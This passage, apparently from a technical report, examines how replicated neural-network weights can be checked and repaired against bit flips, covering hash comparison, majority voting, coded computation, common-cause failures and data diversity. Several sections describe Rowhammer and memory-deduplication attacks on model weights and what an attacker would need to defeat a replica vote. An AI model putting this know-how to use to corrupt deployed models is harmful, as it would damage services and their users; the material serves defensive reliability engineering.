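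Both studies switched off the simulated faults while repeating a step. This is realistic for a transient fault, but a defective GPU may make the same mistake twice, so repeating the work on another GPU is safer. The defective GPUs at ByteDance ranged from some that failed in every replay to one that failed about once in 100 million. Recomputation cannot replace comparing the weights, because if a stored weight is wrong, both calculations use it and give the same result.

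The SpareTrain system (2026) goes further and repeats the whole training computation, according to Xia and colleagues. It reduces the overhead by using idle GPU time and the recomputation that training already does to save memory.

### Coded computation

Error-correcting codes need far less redundancy than full copies, and coded computation applies the same principle to calculations.

Suppose four machines each multiply one part of a weight matrix by the same input, and their results are 3, 5, 2 and 4. A fifth machine holds the sum of the four parts, so its result should be 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 14. A sixth holds the sum of the parts after each is multiplied by its machine's number, so its result should be 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 35.

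If machine 3 returns 9 instead of 2, the four results add up to 21 and their weighted sum is 56. These sums are 7 and 21 higher than the check machines' results. The first difference, 7, is the size of the error, and dividing 21 by 7 gives 3, the number of the faulty machine. Six machines can therefore correct one error. Two full copies would need eight machines and could only detect the error, while three full copies could correct it by majority but would need twelve.

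Dutta and colleagues extended this idea to training whole networks with CodeNet. Training multiplies by each weight matrix in one direction to get the output and in the other to get the gradients, so CodeNet arranges P machines in a square grid and adds two rows and two columns of check machines. Correcting one error takes P + 4√P machines, which is 140 for P = 100, compared with 200 for two copies and 300 for three. The check machines update their combined weights directly at each step rather than recalculating the combinations.

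The team tested CodeNet on a three-layer network for handwritten digits and added artificial errors. They used a grid of 20 machines, and the saving is small at that size.

| Method | Machines | Time for 2,000 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 730 s | Below 50% |
| Two copies | 40 | 14,140 s | 89% |
| CodeNet | 38 | 2,322 s | 89% |

Using two copies was slow because they could only detect an error, and training then had to return to the last checkpoint. CodeNet corrected single errors and continued. Faults occurred about every nine steps in this test, but at the far lower rate that ByteDance observed, returning to a checkpoint would add little to the total training time. The test did not include three copies with a vote, which would have avoided most of the returns but required 20 more machines.

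CodeNet's check machines can update their combined weights because the test used a very simple training rule, in which the update of a sum is the sum of the updates. Optimisers commonly used for present-day models, such as Adam, scale each weight's update separately. This breaks the relation, so software would have to recalculate the combinations after each step.

### What voting cannot repair

Engineers often divide, or shard, a large model among many GPUs, each of which holds only a part. Poolside's training runs have several complete replicas, each sharded this way, so its software can compare GPUs that hold the same part. Some models have only one copy across all their GPUs, so their weights can't be checked by comparing replicas or repaired by majority vote.

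A parity shard would allow repair with only an eighth more memory, whereas a full second copy doubles the memory needed. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of the weights, a ninth GPU could store one parity bit for each group of eight corresponding bits. When a block hash reveals damage on one of the eight, software can calculate the correct bits from the other seven and the parity bits. Disk arrays have long used this method, and it suits a finished model because the parity bits need no updates.

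Comparing stored weights also misses transient faults, such as those that Dumont and colleagues caused with a laser. Detecting these requires comparing outputs, which takes much more compute than comparing the weights of replicas that already exist. A second replica has to process the same input instead of doing other work, and a vote needs a third.

Healthy replicas can also give slightly different outputs if a server groups requests differently. The operator has to either make the arithmetic deterministic or tolerate small differences, and a tolerance can hide small errors. If a language model chooses its words partly at random, all replicas must use the same random numbers.

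Copying the correct bits back does not repair the hardware. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with a memory fault that passed every diagnostic test after a restart. A month later it silently corrupted data again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault. A weak cell under a Rowhammer attack can flip again much sooner. If the same location keeps failing, the operator has to retire the memory row, replace the GPU or stop the program causing the flips.

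### Methods in use and methods only proposed

Training is where companies use these comparisons, and there they mostly serve to find faulty machines.

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Hashing the weights of all replicas | In use for training at Poolside |
| Replaying the same data on two or three replicas | In use at ByteDance after an anomaly |
| Comparing repeated calculations on one GPU | In use for training at ByteDance |
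| Matrix sums taken before rounding | In use at ByteDance for a sample of calculations |
| Shadow replica | Proposed by Ma and colleagues |
| Repeating a step after an unusual update | Tested with simulated faults on models of up to 1.3 billion weights |
| Calculating queries and keys twice | Tested with simulated faults on models of up to about one billion weights |
| Coded computation | Tested with artificial errors on a small network |
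| Replacing damaged blocks by majority | Not reported in any of these works |

Poolside and ByteDance respond to a fault by removing the machine and, where necessary, returning to a checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint loses some progress, but it also discards any errors that have spread through the updates since then. Copying a block from the majority would leave those errors in place.

None of these works describes comparing weights between replicas that serve users, but the parts needed to do so exist. Block hashes take little bandwidth to exchange, and Poolside already copies weights between machines routinely. When a training run restarts, one replica reads the checkpoint from storage and sends the weights to the others over the network. A serving replica with a damaged block could fetch the correct version from another replica in the same way, probably faster than from disk.

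For most services, a stored fingerprint would be enough to decide which copy is correct. A vote is more useful if an attacker has taken over one machine and changed both its weights and its fingerprints, because two replicas on other machines would still outvote it.

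## How replicas come to share the same error

In the example with 70 billion weights, an hourly vote among three replicas let a wrong bit through about once in 34 million years. That figure holds only if a flip in one replica does not make the same flip in another more likely. The probability that two copies of a given bit are both wrong is then about p², or 10^−24 in the example. If a single event can flip the bit in both copies, the probability is no longer p², and the vote returns the wrong value whenever such an event flips both.

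A common-cause fault is one event or source that puts the same error into several replicas. Safety engineers have long faced this problem in industrial plants, where sensors or pumps back each other up. In a lecture on safety assessment, Zio (2025) warns that analysts who leave out such dependent failures grossly underestimate the risk.

### The beta-factor model

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes the most common way to include these failures, the beta-factor model. It splits the failure rate λ of each item into an independent part and a shared part:

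λ = λ_independent + λ_shared

β = λ_shared / λ

β is the fraction of an item's failures that strike all the other items too. For three copies of a bit, each wrong with a small probability p, this gives

P(majority wrong) ≈ βp + 3(1 − β)²p²

Each replica in the example has about 1.1 flips between checks. If β is 1%, the expected number of shared wrong bits per interval is 0.01 × 1.1, or about 0.011. Independent flips add only 3 × 10^−12, so the shared ones are about three billion times as frequent. With hourly checks, a wrong bit would get past the vote about every four days.

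| Copies | Expected wrong bits after the vote, all flips independent | The same with β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−12 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1 × 10^−23 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 4 × 10^−35 | 0.011 |

If a fraction β = 0.01 of bit flips are shared by all copies, a majority vote among three copies reduces errors by a factor of 1/β, or 100, and adding more copies brings no further improvement. Shared flips outnumber the independent errors that survive the vote as soon as β exceeds 3p, where p is the probability that a given bit flips in one copy. Here, 3p is three in a trillion.

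The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement on neural networks. Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. According to Rausand, the safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, design differences and staff training. The checklist gives a β between 0.5 and 5% for the units that process sensor signals, and between 1 and 10% for the sensors.

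These ranges don't carry over directly to weights. Two sensors have a common-cause failure if both stop working, in whatever way, but a bit-by-bit majority vote among three replicas fails only where the same bit is wrong in two of them. β should therefore be far below 1% for most physical disturbances, though it is 100% for a damaged file that every replica loads. A single average over such different causes is not much use, so an operator has to look at each cause separately.

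The model also assumes that a fault affects either one copy or all of them, but with three copies, an error in two is enough to make the vote fail.

Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a checkpoint and every replica copies that checkpoint, the cosmic ray is the root cause and the shared checkpoint is the coupling factor. Six coupling factors matter for replicas.

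| What the replicas share | Evidence | Check that can still reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| A source | Observed in a storage service; only reasoned for weights | A fingerprint computed before the damage |
| An update | Observed in training | Comparing or repeating calculations before the gradients are averaged |
| Physical memory | Shown in experiments, but not with weights | A stored fingerprint, or a replica on another machine |
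| An environment | Joint failures observed in industry; identical flips only reasoned | Usually an ordinary comparison, because the flips differ |
| A weakness | Repeatable faults shown on one chip; only reasoned for several | A stored fingerprint |
| A faulty repair | Shown in experiments with databases | A fingerprint of the source, checked before copying |

### One damaged source

When Poolside restarts a training run, one replica reads the checkpoint from Amazon's S3 storage service and broadcasts the weights to the others. This avoids overloading the connection to S3, which slows down clients that make too many requests. But if a bit flips in the file or in the reading replica's memory before the broadcast, every replica starts with the same wrong weight. Poolside regularly compares hashes between replicas, but this comparison misses the error because the hashes match.

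Saving has the same weak point, because the machines of one replica write the checkpoint. If a bit flips in that replica after the latest hash comparison, the wrong weight can be saved in the checkpoint. If training continues, the next comparison reveals the difference, because the other replicas still have the correct weight. But if the run crashes before that comparison and restarts from this checkpoint, every replica loads the wrong weight. Poolside does not report that this has happened.

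The replicas could close most of this gap by comparing hashes immediately before saving and storing the agreed hashes with the checkpoint. After a restart, each replica would check the weights it receives against those hashes. This check would detect damage that occurred in storage, in the replica that reads the checkpoint, or on the network. Like the hash check in INTELLECT-2, it cannot detect an error that was already in the weights when the software computed the hashes.

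Backup systems had this problem long before neural networks became large. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes a pair of processes in which the main process regularly sends its state to the backup. If that state contains a corrupted data structure, the main process crashes, and the backup takes over with the same corruption and crashes too.

The best-documented real case is the failure of S3 on 20 July 2008. Its servers shared information about the state of the system through a gossip protocol, in which each server forwards the information it receives. A handful of messages each had one wrong bit. Data Center Knowledge quotes Amazon's explanation that these messages were still readable but contained false information about the system. Amazon protected customers' data with checksums, but not these messages, so the error spread to the whole service. *Root Cause* (2008), a post on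 All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, confirms that single-bit corruption caused the failure.

Having many servers did not help, because each accepted the wrong information from another. Engineers had to stop all communication between them, clear the shared state and start again. They finished stopping and clearing at 11:05 and restored internal communication at 14:20. Amazon then added checksums to the messages. The incident shows that one wrong bit can spread through a large system when the copying step has no check, although it did not involve a neural network.

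An error older than the first fingerprint is harder to detect. For a finished model, the operator can compare the weights with the developer's original file. During training there is no such file, because each checkpoint is supposed to differ from the previous one. Repeating the training steps from an older checkpoint on other machines would reveal a difference if the arithmetic is deterministic.

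### One wrong gradient

Data-parallel training spreads an error to every replica, even if each has its own memory and copy of the checkpoint. Suppose four replicas calculate the gradients 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 for a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.02, so a simple update rule that subtracts a tenth of the average gives a new weight of 0.498.

Now suppose an exponent bit flips in the third gradient and multiplies it by 16, from 0.01 to 0.16. The average becomes 0.0575, and all four replicas change the weight to 0.49425. None of them has a memory fault, each has applied the update correctly, and their hashes match.

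Averaging gradients across replicas dilutes small errors. With 64 replicas, it would reduce the largest gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured, 5.1%, to about 0.08% of one replica's gradient. On eight of their 15 defective machines, the error never reached 1% before averaging. But a flip in a high exponent bit can multiply a value by far more than 64, so that the faulty replica dominates the average. A flip that shrinks a gradient is much less harmful, because it only removes part of one replica's contribution.

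Extreme values can also waste the work of every replica. Training software usually limits the gradient's norm (its overall size) to a maximum τ. If the norm ‖G‖ exceeds τ, the software multiplies every entry by τ/‖G‖. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found that a fault can make the norm overflow to infinity, which reduces this factor to zero and discards the entire gradient. The optimiser still changes the weights, because it continues in the direction of earlier updates. In data-parallel training, one faulty replica could cause this on thousands of GPUs at once, but this is the paper's extrapolation from experiments on a single GPU.

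During training at Poolside, a defective machine's errors showed up in the global gradient norm. The software calculates that norm from the combined gradient, so the errors had already entered the calculation that all replicas share. Other companies report silent corruption often enough for this to matter. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, though neither count measures how many wrong gradients reached the weights.

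Xia and colleagues reproduced the effect under controlled conditions with two language models of about 130 million weights. They corrupted 100,000 values on one worker in 1% of the training steps and left the weights and the other workers alone. Faults in the gradients of most parts of the network changed the course of training by similarly large amounts.

A single bad update may do no lasting harm. In the single-GPU study, the loss 500 steps after a one-step fault was 4.30, the same as without a fault. After a nine-step fault, it was 4.35. Later gradient updates can correct a wrong weight during training, but a finished model no longer receives them.

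To reveal the error, software has to repeat the calculation or use a shadow replica before averaging. Checking the size of the weight updates takes less computation and can warn of an error either before or after averaging. A check before averaging can identify the faulty machine. After averaging, all replicas get the same value and make the same decision, which avoids separate false alarms on thousands of machines but makes the faulty machine harder to find.

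A stored reference also helps here if it covers the results of a calculation rather than the weights. The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues runs a short, deterministic training job on each machine and compares the results with precomputed correct values. Because these values don't come from the replicas, the test could detect an error that all the replicas share. However, it runs only while no customer is using the machine, and some of the defective machines had passed it before they began to fail.

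### One physical copy behind several

What appear to software as three copies of a model can be a single copy in the memory chip. Many cloud servers run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. To save space, the server can use deduplication, which finds memory pages with the same content and keeps one for all the virtual machines to read. If a program writes to a shared page, the server first makes a private copy, so the other virtual machines are unaffected.

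A bit flip gets around that protection because no program has written to the page. Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) exploited this in *Flip Feng Shui*. The attacker's virtual machine held a page with the same content as one in the victim's, and the server merged the two into one physical page containing a weak memory cell. Rowhammer then flipped a bit in that page, which changed it for both machines. In one attack, the team altered a stored login key so that an attacker could break it and log in. In another, flips made a victim's computer install a tampered program.

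The experiment did not involve neural networks, but copies of a model are well suited to merging because they are identical by design. If three virtual machines on one server hold the same weights in main memory, deduplication can reduce them to a single copy. One flip then changes the weights for all three, so they still agree and the vote misses the error. *Flip Feng Shui*, a summary by VUSec, the research group behind the attack, advises cloud providers to turn deduplication off. Operators can also check memory use for signs of merging, since three separate copies of a 15 GB model take up 45 GB.

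Replicas on separate GPUs have separate memory, but they may load their weights from the same copy of the model file in the server's main memory, where the operating system keeps recently read files to avoid reading the disk again. If a bit flips in that copy, every GPU that loads the model from it gets the same wrong weight. Reloading the model may repeat the error, because the system can supply the cached copy instead of the intact file on the disk. No experiment with model files has shown this, but it follows from how file caches work, and the attack on the login key changed a cached file in the same way.

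Requests to a language model can also share an error when they use the same cached instructions, because they all read the same physical copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated a bit flip in this copy in 120 trials. Depending on the bit, the flip changed between 28 and 90% of the answers to requests with those instructions, while answers to requests with different instructions did not change. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests. If an operator asked such a server the same question three times and took the majority answer, all three answers would rely on the same corrupted copy.

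A stored fingerprint of the weights reveals all these errors if the software computed it before the flip and checks it against the same memory that the model uses. Comparing replicas also reveals them if at least one replica is on a different machine and loaded the model independently.

### One environment

Replicas in the same building may share a power supply and cooling, and a solar storm can reach machines that are far apart. Zio uses a shared power supply to illustrate dependence between two components, and lists the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as a real example of common-cause failure. One event can disable many machines, but it endangers a vote among replicas only if it also flips the same bits in more than one of them.

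A cooling failure that makes flips more likely in every replica usually should not give the replicas the same errors. Suppose it raises the probability of a flip a thousandfold in all three replicas of the 70-billion-weight model, from 10^−12 to 10^−9 per bit. Each replica then has about 1,100 flips between checks instead of one. With blocks of 1 MB, about 27 of the 140,000 blocks would have three different hashes, so the software would need the bit-by-bit vote. But the expected number of bits with a wrong majority is only about 3 × 10^−6, or one chance in 300,000 per check.

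Rausand gives a similar example with gas detectors in one room. High humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but they normally fail at different times, possibly far apart. With regular checks, a failed detector can therefore be found and replaced before the next one fails. The same applies to replicas, as long as repairs keep pace with the flips.

A long interruption of power or refresh is an exception, because once all the charge has leaked away, two chips with the same arrangement of true cells and anti-cells would contain the same wrong data, whatever they held before. This would change enough bits to make the model useless, and the machine would probably have crashed already.

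Failures can also spread through the workload. If a service removes a damaged replica, the others must handle its requests and may run hotter. Zio calls this kind of spread a cascading failure and cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In replicated weights, a cascade would raise the error rate of the remaining replicas without giving them identical flips.

### The same weakness in every replica

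Operators tend to buy identical machines and install the same software on them, which makes the machines easier to manage. Most of the typical coupling factors Rausand lists are similarities of this kind: the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff and location.

Software is the clearest source of shared errors. Poolside noticed an unwanted number conversion in its checkpoint program because it affected one replica and not the others. If the program had converted the numbers on every replica, all the hashes would have matched and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Deterministic arithmetic, which the hash comparison needs, makes such a match more likely because the same mistake then gives exactly the same result on every replica.

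The evidence is weaker for hardware. Breier and colleagues caused repeatable damage with electromagnetic pulses, but they tested only one memory chip. The damage might be identical in several devices of the same design.

Rowhammer seems much less likely to give replicas the same error, because each chip has its weak cells in different places. The probability of identical flips by chance depends on the number of weak cells. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 1.28 × 10^11 bits. If n of these bits lie on weak cells on each of two cards, and the weak cells are spread at random, the expected number of bits that are weak on both cards is n² / (1.28 × 10^11).

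| Attack and card | Weak cells under the model, per card | Bits expected to be weak on both cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, A6000 | 240 | 0.0000005 |
| GDDRHammer, A6000 | 11,000 | 0.001 |
| GPUThor, A6000 | 1.7 million | 23 |
| GPUThor, A5000 | 5.6 million | about 250 |

With the attack known in 2025, two cards were very unlikely to have a flippable bit in the same position. With GPUThor, two A5000 cards would have about 250 such bits in common, of which about 15 would be top exponent bits. In a vote among three replicas, the same error on any two cards wins, and there are three possible pairs, so these numbers triple. The estimate is rough because it ignores that a cell flips in only one direction, and it counts every cell that flipped during a day of hammering per memory bank. It also assumes that weak cells are spread at random, while real ones may cluster.

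An attacker who hammers the cards without knowing which weak bits they share will mostly cause different flips on each, and the vote will repair them. To defeat the vote, the attacker needs access to at least two of the machines, a map of the weak cells on each, and enough time to flip the same bit on both before the next comparison.

An attacker does not have to rely on coincidence to give replicas the same error. *Flip Feng Shui* first found a suitable weak cell and then got the victim's data placed on it. If the attacker can do this on each machine, the weak cells can be anywhere in memory. An attacker who takes over the machines through their page tables has more power and can write the same wrong weight into every replica. Either attack has to succeed on most of the machines, so the number of machines matters.

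So the counter-argument holds for accidents and careless attacks, but not against an attacker who can choose where the data is stored in memory or write to memory directly. Nobody has demonstrated an attack that puts the same flip into replicas on separate machines. A fingerprint stored out of the attacker's reach would reveal such a flip, even if all the replicas match.

### A repair that spreads the error

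Suppose replicas A and B have the same wrong value in a block, and C has the right one. Before the repair, the hashes disagree, and an engineer could still find out why. The software then copies the block from A to C, overwriting the correct data. All the hashes now match, and the log records a successful repair.

Many systems treat one copy as the reference instead of taking a vote. *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance* (Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues, 2017) tested eight widely used storage systems that keep several copies of their data. Each trial introduced a single fault into one block on one machine, so the correct data still existed elsewhere.

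In two of the systems, the mechanism that keeps copies consistent spread the corruption. Redis copies data from a leader to several followers. When the team corrupted the leader's data file, Redis did not detect the error, because the file had no checksums, and synchronisation copied the corrupted data to the followers. Cassandra uses a procedure called read repair to replace outdated versions of the data. With compression switched off, Cassandra did not check the data against a checksum, and read repair copied the corrupted version to intact replicas.

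Kafka, which stores messages in order, had checksums and detected the damage. But it treated the corrupted message as the result of a crash during writing and deleted it along with all later messages. The damaged machine could still become the leader, and users then no longer received the deleted messages, even though other machines had them.

The versions tested date from 2017 or earlier, and the faults were artificial, but the mechanism is general. A repair procedure needs a rule for choosing the correct copy, and the rules in these systems, such as following the leader, did not depend on whether the data was intact.

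The same choice arises when a training system replaces a failed replica. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the failed replica on new GPUs. The system is designed to return all GPUs to a consistent state, in which their weights result from the same training data. The new replica needs weights from a checkpoint or a surviving replica, and consistency does not guarantee that those weights are correct.

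Software can prevent most of these losses by checking the source block against a trusted fingerprint before copying it. During training, when no such fingerprint exists, it can instead keep the outvoted version of the block for a while. Repeating the latest training steps on another machine would then show which version was right, and the software could restore the outvoted one if needed.

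## Making replicas fail differently

Operators can make shared errors less likely by reducing what the replicas have in common. Running the replicas in different places takes little extra work. Training a different network for each one takes far more, and operators can then no longer compare the replicas' weights exactly.

### Separate places and sources

More copies add little if they tend to fail together. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, estimate how long it takes for every copy in a set to fail. In their model, each extra copy multiplies that time by αM/R, where M is the average time until a copy fails, R is the time it takes to repair one, and α is 1 for independent copies and smaller for dependent ones. For a hard disk with M = 1.4 million hours and R = 20 minutes, an extra copy multiplies the time by 4.2 million if the copies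 are independent, but by only ten in the most pessimistic case, where α is about 2.4 millionths.

The model covers lost copies rather than identical wrong bits. These factors therefore don't apply to a vote on weights, but the remedies are much the same.

| What differs between replicas | What this prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Several replicas sharing one physical copy in memory | None if the service already uses several machines |
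| Power supply and site | Loss of all replicas at once; rarely identical flips | Slower copying between sites |
| Maker and type of memory | Faults that repeat at the same addresses; attacks that work on only one type | No bulk discount, more types to maintain |
| Administrator | One person's mistake or stolen password changing every replica | More staff |
| Storage service | Every replica loading the same damaged file | A second stored copy |

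A single event can disable replicas at different sites. Baker and colleagues describe a New York company whose data centre was destroyed on 11 September 2001. A second centre across the river took over as planned, but staff could not reach it in the chaos, and it eventually stopped. The British Library's digital archive also divides administration, so that no single administrator can affect more than one replica.

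Running replicas on different hardware makes the vote harder to attack. If two of three replicas run on cards that no Rowhammer attack has yet succeeded against, such as the Ada cards that resisted GPUThor, those two will outvote any flips on the third. But different GPUs may add numbers in a different order, so the weights of replicas in training would diverge. A finished model doesn't have this problem because its stored weights are the same on any hardware.

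Replicas can also load the model from different storage services and compare hashes before they start. This helps only if the services received the file separately or before any damage occurred.

An offline reference copy protects against an attacker who has taken over every connected machine. It is cheap to store, since a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 140 GB, but it can be hard to notice when the copy decays. In an example by Baker and colleagues, a mirrored pair of disks lasts 32 years on average if nobody looks for hidden damage, and about 6,100 years if someone checks it three times a year. Checking an offline copy means fetching and connecting it, which can cause damage. An insider could also alter the copy, and the change might go unnoticed for longer than on a connected disk. It makes sense to keep the model's block hashes, about 4.5 MB, on a read-only medium for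 frequent checks, and to fetch the offline weights only for repairs and occasional audits.

### The same weights in different cells

The electromagnetic pulses repeatedly damaged the same memory addresses on one chip, and some disturbances might damage the same addresses in several devices. If each replica stores its weights in a different order, such a fault hits different weights in each one.

Suppose a block holds the INT8 weights 20, −30, 5 and 12. Copy A stores them in this order. Copy B flips the last digit of each weight's binary address, and copy C flips the first.

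| Address | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| 01 | −30 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 11 | 12 | 5 | −30 |

Now the top bit at address 00 flips in all three copies. If all had used the same order, each would hold −108 instead of 20, and the vote would confirm the error. With different orders, the software puts the weights back in their original order and finds this:

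| Correct weight | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −108 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| −30 | −30 | 98 | −30 | −30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −123 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

*CRAFT* (Nguyen, Imran and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rearrangement to protect a single copy stored in newer types of memory, whose cells can get stuck at 0 or 1. A stuck cell does no harm if its value matches the bit it should hold. The method can arrange the 16 weights of a block in 16 ways, invert their bits, or swap their important and unimportant bits, and it chooses the combination in which stuck cells do the least harm. Recording the choice takes 1.17% more storage.

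Inverting every bit in one replica protects against different faults than shuffling does. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (2008), Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues applied this idea to a web server by running two versions of it, one of which stored user IDs with all but the top bit inverted. If an attacker wrote the same value into both versions, it stood for a different user in each, and the system raised an alarm. The method needs no secret, because no value stands for the same user in both versions.

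For weights, the benefit depends on what the fault does to a bit:

- If it forces the top bit to 1, a plain copy of 20 becomes −108. The inverted copy already has a 1 there, so it still gives 20, and comparing the two reveals the fault.
- If it reverses the bit, whatever the bit was, both copies give −108 and the comparison shows nothing. Shuffling would reveal this fault.
- If it overwrites a whole block with the byte 11111110, shuffling doesn't help, because every weight becomes −2 in every copy. The inverted copy gives 1 instead.

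Inverting some copies cannot guarantee a correct majority among three. Each bit can be stored only as itself or inverted, so at least two copies must store it the same way, and a fault that forces stored bits to one value can make both wrong. Inversion is therefore better for detecting errors than for repairing them.

Encrypting each replica with its own key can make their failures differ more, depending on the cipher. Some ciphers only invert a secret selection of bits, so a flip at a given position still has the same effect in every copy. Others scramble whole blocks. If a block is 128 bits long, one flip turns its eight 16-bit weights into random values that differ from copy to copy. The damage is larger but much easier to detect, and a vote can still repair it if the other copies of each weight are intact. Baker and colleagues point out that losing a single shared key makes every copy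 useless, a danger that separate keys avoid.

None of these methods reduces chance coincidences. Two A5000 cards under a GPUThor attack would still have about 250 vulnerable bits in common, whatever the order of the weights. But if the order is secret, the attacker cannot tell which cells hold the same weight. The software needs extra time to restore the original order before it compares hashes or uses the weights. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues tested their method on a web server, and using it for neural network replicas remains a proposal.

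### Voting between different networks

Replicas can also be different networks trained for the same task. If a flip ruins one of three, the other two can usually outvote it. But their weights differ even without damage, so comparing them bit by bit can't reveal a flip. An undamaged network also sometimes disagrees with the others because it learned something different.

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured this disagreement without adding any faults. They trained networks of two designs, with one or two bits per value, to recognise handwritten digits, and compared pairs of them on 10,000 test pictures. One convolutional network, a design common for images, was wrong on 0.42% of the pictures, and a version that used two bits instead of one for its activations was wrong on 0.49%.

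The two networks gave the same wrong answer on 0.21% of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.002%, so the overlap was about a hundred times as large. Pairing the first network with one of the simpler design reduced shared wrong answers only to 0.19%, and raised the rate of disagreement from 0.46% to 1.58%.

Even the lower rate is too high to treat each disagreement as a fault. At ten pictures per second, the two convolutional networks would disagree about every 22 seconds even when both are healthy. An operator could instead watch for a change in the rate. If one network collapsed, the change would show up almost immediately. But if a flip raised the rate only from 0.46% to 0.56%, the operator would need roughly 40,000 pictures to distinguish the increase from chance.

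Adding the two networks' output scores raised accuracy to 99.63%, slightly above either network alone. It also avoids disagreements, which removes the warning they would provide.

### NAPER: different networks with weights that can be checked

Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, found a way to check and repair the weights of two different networks. The networks have the same structure but come from separate training runs, so each layer of one has a matching layer in the other. NAPER also stores the sum of each pair of matching weights:

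δ = base weight + redundant weight

It then works as follows:

1. Before using a layer, the software adds the two networks' weights and compares the results with the stored sums.
2. If they differ, it calculates a checksum of that layer in each network and compares it with a stored value. This shows which network has changed. If neither has, the fault is in δ.
3. The healthy network continues to answer, while the software repairs the other when it has time.
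4. To repair a weight, the software subtracts the healthy network's weight from δ. If δ itself is wrong, it calculates the sum again.

Suppose the base weight is 20 and the redundant weight is −30, so their sum, δ, is −10. A bit flip changes the base weight to −108. The sum is now −138, which doesn't match δ, and the checksum shows that the error is in the base network. Subtracting the redundant weight from δ recovers the correct weight, −10 − (−30) = 20.

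When both networks are healthy, the software averages their outputs, which usually improves accuracy in a way that three identical copies cannot. Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER with simulated random flips on a small NVIDIA computer with 4 GB of memory. With or without flips, NAPER was about 40% faster than voting among three identical copies, mainly because it compares the weights once instead of twice. With the shortest time limits, it was also 4.2 percentage points more accurate on average.

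The next table compares three methods. The accuracy and time figures are for fault-free runs of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, on pictures in 100 categories. The memory figures come from tests with ResNet classifiers.

| Method | Extra memory | Accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical copies | 200% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| One copy, a checksum and a backup on disk | Under 2% | 57.1% | 0.5 |
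| NAPER | About 201% | 64.3% | 0.5 |

NAPER therefore has two advantages over a plain backup, the accuracy of two networks and uninterrupted service. Reloading from disk sometimes took too long for the camera-like task in the test, but a service that can wait for a reload needs far less memory.

Repair fails if two of the three stored parts (the base weights, the redundant weights and δ) have faults in the same layer, because the subtraction then relies on damaged data. Detection can also fail. If the top bit of −30 flips too, the two changes cancel, as they can in any plain sum. The first step then detects no error, so the software never calculates the checksums.

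Two faults in one layer are unlikely when flips are rare, but the tests used error rates as high as one wrong bit in 100,000. The largest layers of ResNet-20, one of the networks tested, have 36,864 weights, or about 1.2 million bits at 32 bits each. At the highest error rate, each of the three parts would have about 12 flips in such a layer. NAPER could repair the layer only if the flips were confined to one part.

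Rounding is another weakness, which Rajagede and colleagues do not discuss. A stored floating-point sum is slightly inexact, so the recovered weight may differ from the original in its last bits. Such a difference would hardly affect the network's answers, but a hash of the weights would no longer match. Adding the bit patterns as whole numbers would make the repair exact.

### How independent are separately made programs?

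Engineers faced the same question with ordinary software long before they faced it with neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. This can greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 in total were right more than 99.9% of the time.

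But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the 45 programming faults involved more than one version, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not always true with limited precision.

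Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and originally concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more testing cannot prove independence for very reliable systems. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 100,000, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in ten billion. Confirming that rate would take billions of tests.

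*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points.

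Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for three would have been only about 0.3. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but not the ones that many programs shared.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

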